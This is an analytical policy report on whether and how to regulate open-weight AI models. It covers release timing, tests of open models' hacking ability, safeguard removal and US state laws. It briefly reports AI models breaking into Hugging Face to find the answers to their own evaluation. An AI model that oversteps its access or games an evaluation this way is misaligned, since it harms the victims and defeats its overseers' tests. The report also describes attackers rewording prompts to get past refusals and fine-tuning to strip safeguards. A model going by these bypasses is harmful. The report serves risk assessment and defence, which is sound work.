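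### The value of being able to withdraw a model

Economists have studied similar investment decisions. A company can't get its money back from a factory if demand is lower than expected, so it may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable on average. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies should adopt AI, summarises the economists' finding that an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally need more than a positive expected value, because being able to wait is valuable.

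A developer with a finished model is in a similar position. It can host the model first and publish the weights later, but once it publishes them, it can no longer limit people to the hosted version.

The figures in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. A model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed. A harmless model stays useful for five years, and each year it is worth 20 units to society if the developer publishes the weights and 12 if the developer only hosts it. If the model is dangerous, publishing the weights causes a net loss of 600 units. Hosting it causes a loss of 50, because the developer notices the misuse within a year and withdraws the model.

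| Choice | Harmless model (90%) | Dangerous model (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 100 | −600 | 30 |
| Keep the model closed for five years | 60 | −50 | 49 |
| Host it for a year, then publish if no danger appears | 92 | −50 | 77.8 |

Publishing now has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

A regulator who asked only whether publication would do more good than harm on average would therefore allow it. Waiting a year is still much better, because it loses 8 units if the model is harmless and saves 550 if it is dangerous.

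Publishing now becomes the best choice if the probability of danger is below 8 ÷ 558, or about 1.4%. If better testing reduced the probability from 10% to 1%, publishing now would be worth 93 units and waiting 90.6. On these figures, irreversibility is a reason to test thoroughly and to delay release if serious doubt remains, but not to keep every capable model closed.

The calculation also assumes that the developer would notice the danger and act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from earlier work that waiting has option value only if there is a real decision to make later. A developer that doesn't monitor its service, or won't give up the revenue, has no useful option to withdraw. If the developer catches the danger only half the time and otherwise publishes after a year, with the same loss of 600, the expected value of waiting falls from 77.8 to 50.3.

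Theft could also remove the option. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and closed models are attractive targets because they are, on average, more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of being stolen during the year, and the theft caused a loss of 600 units, waiting would be worth 72.3 units. The risk of theft therefore weakens the argument but does not overturn it, and it gives lawmakers a reason to require developers of closed models to protect their weights.

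### Benefits that nobody can withdraw

Users of open models also benefit from irreversibility, because they keep their copies even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses interest.

Users of closed models have no such security. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The British government has since been assessing what losing access to leading AI models would cost the country (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A government can thus withdraw a model from people who have not misused it. In the example, this risk would reduce a closed model's value to below 12 units a year.

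But a developer that waits a year can still provide the permanent benefit afterwards, while nobody can reverse the harm from a dangerous release. The loss in the meantime may be serious, for example if companies need the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The developer may also come to prefer the revenue from a closed model and never publish. A law that required a delay could address this by setting an end date, after which the developer would be free to publish unless the tests had found a specific danger.

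### Releases that move abroad

A country's rules may have little effect if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open models are already Chinese and wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), closing access by itself moves the security problem to places that governments can see and control less well, rather than solving it. The paper also supports safety evaluations before release as one of several layers of protection.

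In the numerical example, waiting saves the 550 units only if nobody else publishes a similar model. If a foreign developer had already done so, the danger would exist whatever the American developer decided. Counting only the value of a harmless model, publishing now would then be worth 90 units and waiting 82.8. Even if no equivalent model exists yet, waiting may not delay the danger for long. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

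Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be at risk too. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a commercial reason to comply, but it would not affect a developer content to publish weights from abroad unless hosting sites also refused to distribute the weights.

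Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which shows that not all Chinese developers oppose such precautions. But the staged release was voluntary, and a competitor could have published a similar model immediately.

This objection applies less to equal testing than to special rules for open models, because an American developer could not avoid equal testing by keeping its weights private.

### The charge of regulatory capture

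Closed developers would gain commercially if the law made open releases harder. Some critics accuse Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, of seeking that advantage.

The most prominent is David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In July 2026 he objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, because American companies build on them. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). The next month he compared a possible AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences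 in the US, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to ban everything that makes open models good. He also finds its complaints about distillation hypocritical, since Anthropic trained its own models on pirated books and had to pay a large settlement.

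Amodei acknowledged in July that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". In August he added that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training spend. Amodei also said he wanted rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks.

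The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker answer to the same claim about its strongest open competitors. Moonshot AI, for example, would not qualify because it is too large and its models are too capable.

Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic as well. Its other two proposals, tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, would mainly hold back its Chinese competitors, so the charge of commercial self-interest is more plausible against those proposals than against testing.

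Published weights would be impossible to recall even if Anthropic's motives were entirely commercial. The argument for stricter rules depends on that fact, on how dangerous the models are and on whether a delay prevents harm, and outsiders can examine all three. People with different interests also accept much of the argument. Z.AI, itself an open developer, helped to write a framework with stricter requirements for open developers. Many signatories of the industry letter have a commercial interest in open models, but that doesn't refute their arguments either.

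Sacks has treated Anthropic's motives as a separate question from the merits of regulation. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he conceded in March 2026 that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, but he still considered it excessive to require Washington's permission for new models.

A developer's motive matters when outsiders can't check its claims. If a developer of closed models cites unpublished tests to show that a competitor's model is dangerous, or proposes a threshold that would exempt its own products, regulators have reason to demand the evidence. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers think capability is the right basis for exemptions but do not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone.

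A well-intentioned rule can also harm competition. CaseMark accepts Amodei's account of his motives but still expects that a testing process only the richest laboratories can manage would protect them from competitors. A government could address much of that objection by paying for small developers' tests and publishing the criteria in advance.

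## Does releasing the weights add risk at the same capability?

A capability test measures how dangerous a model could be if misused, but not how much of that danger comes from publishing the weights, because people misuse closed models too. If a closed model and an open one are equally good at finding flaws in software, the difference in risk depends largely on how much harm the developer's controls on the closed model prevent.

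### What to compare a release with

The marginal risk of a release is a difference between two outcomes:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Without the release, attackers could still do harm using search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools. They would also have closed models, perhaps including the same model behind a hosted service, and every open model already in circulation. Attributing all the harm people could do with a model to its release therefore exaggerates the risk. Pointing out that a closed model can do the same things is just as misleading if it ignores the controls on that closed model.

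Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a standard test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, an analyst first names a specific threat and describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself, and states the assumptions. They applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. This finding reflects the evidence available at the time, which concerned much weaker models than today's.

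The risk added by releasing a model's weights can change as models improve. Releasing a chatbot that explains a hacking technique may add little risk, because people can find similar information with a search engine. No search engine can carry out an attack by itself over many hours, so models that can should be compared with closed models and existing attack software. The first open model with a dangerous skill may add a lot of risk, but a similar one released three months later may add much less because the skill is already openly available.

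### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

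Benchmark scores are noisy, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from resampled data. They used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scored 151.6 on the index, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November. On the scores alone, K2.6 had passed only GPT-5. But its uncertainty range ran from 148 to 159, so a lenient test could count it as level with both.

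Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to misuse, since an attacker's target is unlikely to resemble a published test question.

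The lag also depends on the skill. In a summary from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. A single benchmark can suggest a very different lag. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, where models have to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed both.

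### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested recent Chinese open models for hacking ability.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. The easiest 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight suited someone with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier.

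The institute also runs longer tests on simulated networks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats these tests as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

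Together, the tests show a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The tests probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, because the testers made no special effort to improve the models' performance.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar estimate with a different method. It rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The strongest closed models were still far ahead. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

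The two bodies then tested Kimi K3 together, while it was available only as a hosted service. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. ExploitBench gives a model 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how much control its attacks gain over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

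Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the more informative comparison.

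The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers built in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested a copy on the company's own servers, also found the model strong on self-contained tasks and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

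These scores measure the models' capabilities, and may overstate how much help customers can get from the stronger closed models. The government testers ran the capability tests on versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards were active and did not stop it from attempting attacks.

In a separate test of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI found that the model refused more often when requests were openly malicious. It refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a harmful purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards.

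Open models are also cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker with many possible targets may prefer a weaker model at about a seventieth of the Anthropic models' price.

### What a lag of a few months implies

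The argument that open models are harmless because closed ones are more capable holds only temporarily when the lag is short. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had observed. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. UK AISI does not predict that they will, because the earlier lag does not show whether open developers can repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 had not done so in July. The frontier has also moved since then. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which contains no planted flaw.

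The short lag also weakens the case for restricting a particular release. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open model. If a government had stopped that release, the public would still have had a stronger open model 41 days later, when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.

A calculation with invented figures shows how both points can be true. Closed models acquire a new hacking skill in month 0. Defenders need 12 months to fix the weaknesses it exposes, and until then open models with the skill cause 10 units of additional harm a month. Developer A could publish a model with the skill in month 5, and developer B will have one ready in month 7.

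| What happens | Months with an open model before defences are ready | Additional harm |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes in month 5 | 7 | 70 |
| A holds back and B publishes in month 7 | 5 | 50 |
| Every developer waits until month 12 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, open release by all developers causes 70 units of harm, but stopping only developer A from releasing its weights prevents just 20. A government should use the figure of 70 if it can bind every developer, and 20 if it can bind only A.

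The harm also depends on how long defenders need. If they need 36 months, as they might for a threat that requires new vaccines, A's release leads to 31 months of exposure and 310 units of harm. Stopping A still prevents only 20 units, now about 6% of the total. So the slower the defence, the more valuable an agreement among all developers is compared with restraint by one.

Even a brief delay can help if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 added two weeks to that lag. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

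Two weeks may not be long enough for software companies. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. In this case, defenders would gain more from delivering fixes faster than from a short delay in publishing the weights.

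### Attacks with open and closed models

Tests show what attackers could do, but marginal risk also depends on which models they use and what they would do without those models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that suggests closed models can be a poor barrier to attackers. A hacker in Addis Ababa with limited skills used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research reconstructed his work from files on a hacked server he was using. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he continued after rewording those requests.

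Uren thinks that the same hacker could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own computer. If so, publishing Qwen 3.6 added little to what he could already do, but mainly because the closed models' safeguards had failed. Once a closed developer learns of such a case, it can suspend the account and look for similar customers. Nobody can do that with a downloaded copy, so an open model may add risk mainly by letting attacks continue for longer.

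Uren's case also shows how hard it is for providers to police hacking. A security consultant testing a client's network asks a model many of the same things as a criminal would, and a provider that blocked all such requests would lose legitimate customers. This reduces the difference in risk between open and closed models for ordinary attacks. The difference is probably larger where a closed developer checks who its customers are before giving them its strongest model.

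A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that soon after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards. This is evidence that criminals were interested in the model, but not that they did any damage with it.

The strongest public evidence of real attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a "marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide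 availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

That phrase also covers illegal resellers, who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The published account does not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, so it is difficult to estimate how much the open models contributed. If the authorities closed down the resellers, some of their customers would presumably switch to open models. A hosted provider can at least cut off an account that it traces to a reseller.

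According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacks, but the tools did make their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test of whether a model enables a new kind of attack could therefore miss much of the added harm, because an attacker who can try ten times as many companies will find more that have left something unprotected. The NCSC also found that the activity was easy to detect, at least for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

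Three weeks earlier, officials had been more cautious about the evidence. They described a surge in newly discovered software flaws but acknowledged that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible because the attacks in the November post used familiar weaknesses.

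### Open models in defence

Open weights can also reduce harm, and a fair estimate of marginal risk subtracts that benefit. The best-known example is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models.

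Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, according to the company's account in The Stack. The company complained that these models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026). It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the company's credentials in-house. It advised other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

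According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which were searching for the answers to their own evaluation. In this incident, closed models posed the danger and an open model helped defend against it, whereas warnings usually focus on the danger from open models.

But this is a single case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. It also had expert staff and the servers to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital or a small manufacturer may not have. A closed developer could have met much of the need by letting vetted security teams use its model without the usual blocks, although Hugging Face would still have had to send the sensitive data outside the company.

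Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

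Both sides could be right about different defenders. Companies with good security teams may gain more from open models than they lose, while organisations that are slow to update their software may suffer most of the additional attacks. Defenders also may not need the newest model for every task. Cisco, for example, has published open models called Antares that search code for vulnerabilities. Specialised models like these could provide some of the defensive benefit without releasing a general-purpose model that anyone could use for attacks.

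### Biological risk

All of this evidence concerns hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying its test results to other capabilities. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a lack of information may not be the main obstacle. But a single successful attack could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, and nobody can distribute a vaccine as easily as a software update. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the same reason for his concern about biology.

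Closed models may also have stronger safeguards in this area, which could be lost if their developers released the weights. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. Publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards often made its answers less detailed.

This test measured how willing the models were to answer and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident, detailed but wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure, even though it might have hindered an attacker. The results therefore show that protection differs between open and closed models, but not how much practical help an attacker would get.

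OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed and open models already available. The modified model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of danger. It might have added slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models.

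This is the right kind of comparison, although the company that ran it also wanted to release the model. But a finding that gpt-oss added little biological risk in 2025 is almost no evidence about the risk from an open model of late 2026, because open models have improved quickly. The larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6, an open model that came out eight months later. That is more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, which Epoch put at 8 points.

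### Safeguards meant to survive release

Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, by teaching a model to refuse certain requests. UK AISI warns that people can remove these safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply. Teaching refusal doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Some researchers are therefore trying to keep that knowledge out of models from the start, or to remove it before release.

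O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of terms to find training documents that might relate to biological threats, checked those documents with a trained classifier, and removed the ones it identified. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute.

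The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with further training on text about biological threats, the filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could resist.

In the study, a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and an AI agent with a search tool might find such information online. The models tested were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering out more biology to prevent this would make the model less useful to medical researchers.

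Filtering would also be difficult to apply to hacking. Dangerous biological knowledge is a fairly small and specialised part of a training set, but writing good software requires knowing how software fails. Removing everything relevant to an attack would remove much of what a programmer, or Hugging Face's security team, wants from the model. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology, where the consequences of misuse may be worst, than for hacking, where the evidence of actual misuse is strongest.

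Filters will also miss some documents, a weakness that modular training addresses. The developer trains on the full data but lets text on a chosen subject change only a reserved part of the weights, then deletes that part before release. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the training text was mislabeled, their method removed biology with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard method of removing it from a finished model.

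With this approach, a developer could use a single training run to publish a reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted customers. But the evidence so far comes from small models, and a determined group may easily manage seven times a small effort. Amodei called recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training promising, but his statement included no results.

Such safeguards cost developers money and make the published model less capable in some subjects. A blanket exemption from testing, like the one American officials presented in August 2026, gives developers no regulatory reason to add them. A model with lasting safeguards would pass more easily if testers used the weights the developer intends to publish and made a serious attempt to restore what the developer removed.

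## Can duties on open models be met and enforced?

Whether an open developer can meet a legal duty depends on when the duty applies. Before release, any developer can filter the training data, test and document the model, and protect the weights from theft. Other duties assume that the developer still controls the model months later, but an open developer has given up most of that control by publishing the weights.

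### Duties before and after release

| Duty | When it applies | Can an open developer do it? | Who else could do it for downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Before release | Yes, including on versions without safeguards | Modifiers, for their own changes |
| Document the model and publish a safety policy | Before release | Yes | Modifiers, for their own changes |
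| Protect the weights from theft | Before release | Yes, until it publishes them | Nobody needs to |
| Withhold a model that fails its tests | Before release | Yes | Hosts, by refusing to distribute it |
| Report serious incidents | After release | Only those it learns about | Companies that deploy the model |
| Monitor use | After release | Only on its own service | Companies that deploy the model |
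| Cut off a user | After release | Only on its own service | Companies that deploy the model, cloud providers |
| Correct a fault | After release | It can publish a new version but cannot make anyone switch | Whoever runs the copy |
| Shut the model down | After release | Only the copies it runs | Whoever runs the copy, cloud providers |

Many developers of open models also sell hosted access, and on their own service they can do everything in the table. For example, Moonshot AI can suspend a Kimi K3 customer it catches hacking, but that customer can then download the weights and keep hacking.

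The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, was unveiled in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would make top AI companies build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous. A company that had published a model's weights could obey such an order only on its own servers. If a law required companies to be able to stop every copy of a model, they could comply only by never publishing the weights, so the law would in effect ban open release even if it didn't mention open models.

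### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, with no general exemption for open models. Both houses passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger.

The bill required a developer to have the means to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a model. The shutdown covered the training itself and any copies or derivatives "controlled by a developer", so someone who had published the weights would have had to be able to shut down the model on their own servers, but not on anyone else's. The bill limited its cybersecurity duty in much the same way. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them or having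 good reason to believe they had happened, so they would not have broken the rule by failing to notice misuse of someone else's copy.

The bill's restrictions on release were harder for open developers to meet. A developer could not make a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Derivatives included unmodified copies, and the bill did not limit this rule to copies under the developer's control.

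The bill also required developers to explain in detail how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A closed developer could have cited its account checks and filters to show that the risk was reasonable. Showing this would have been much harder for an open developer whose model was safe only as long as it kept refusing dangerous requests. But the bill did not demand zero risk. A court would have considered how carefully the developer had investigated the danger and whether its precautions matched those of developers with comparable models.

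Developers of open models might never have been able to stop filing some of the paperwork. Every developer had to send the state attorney general a compliance statement each year for as long as its model was in public use or available for public use. A closed developer could end that duty by withdrawing the model, but other people might go on using and sharing an open model for decades after its developer withdrew it.

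Enforcement would also have differed between open and closed models. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the market price of the training compute, which would be $20 million for a model that took $200 million of compute. It could also have asked for damages and a court order. A court order can stop a closed developer from offering a dangerous model, but it cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the law would have depended more on deterring open developers before they published.

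### When a fine-tuned model became someone else's

SB 1047 also assigned responsibility for modified models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. Otherwise, only the original developer had those duties.

Take an open, dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Training it takes

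6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A modifier would reach the threshold after training it on another

(3 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^12 tokens,

or 5 trillion. The European Commission's indicative test of a third of the original compute would put the line a little higher, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who only wanted to remove the model's refusals might need 10 million tokens, which takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 500,000 times less than SB 1047's threshold.

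The original developer would therefore have had to anticipate nearly all harmful fine-tuning. That duty is defensible before release, when the developer can test how easily others could make the model dangerous. The bill mostly required reasonable care. It did not make developers automatically liable for whatever a modifier did, which would have been unfair when nobody could have foreseen the changes.

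The definition of a derivative oddly included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, which is how people usually remove safeguards. The legislators probably meant that the full 3 × 10^25 operations would cost more than $10 million, not that fine-tuning each copy would, since they elsewhere told developers to assess the removal of safeguards.

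An open developer could not have used its licence to pass on its liability either, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It has no shutdown duty and does not forbid the release of dangerous models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

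SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether open or closed. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for copying or modification, so uploading the weights counts. An open developer above the threshold must:

- publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them;
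- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report.

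A developer of open models can meet all of these duties. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, a duty that ends when the developer publishes them. The incident rule is less useful for open models because the developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's computer.

SB 53's requirements for a large open developer depend heavily on what the developer promises in its framework. A developer whose framework rules out publishing a model above a certain level of danger has to keep to that limit. If the limit is lax, the state can learn about the danger from the reports but cannot use SB 53 to stop the release.

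New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought it close to SB 53. From January 2027, an open developer will have nearly the same duties in New York as in California, but it will have only 72 hours to report an incident in New York. Illinois has since passed a similar law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

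Both states removed most of the difficulty for open developers by giving up the power to prevent a release. But a state can use that power before publication, when an open developer is as able to comply as a closed one.

### The FRONTIER Act: publishing weights as a new deployment

Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models. As of 4 December 2026, none had become law.

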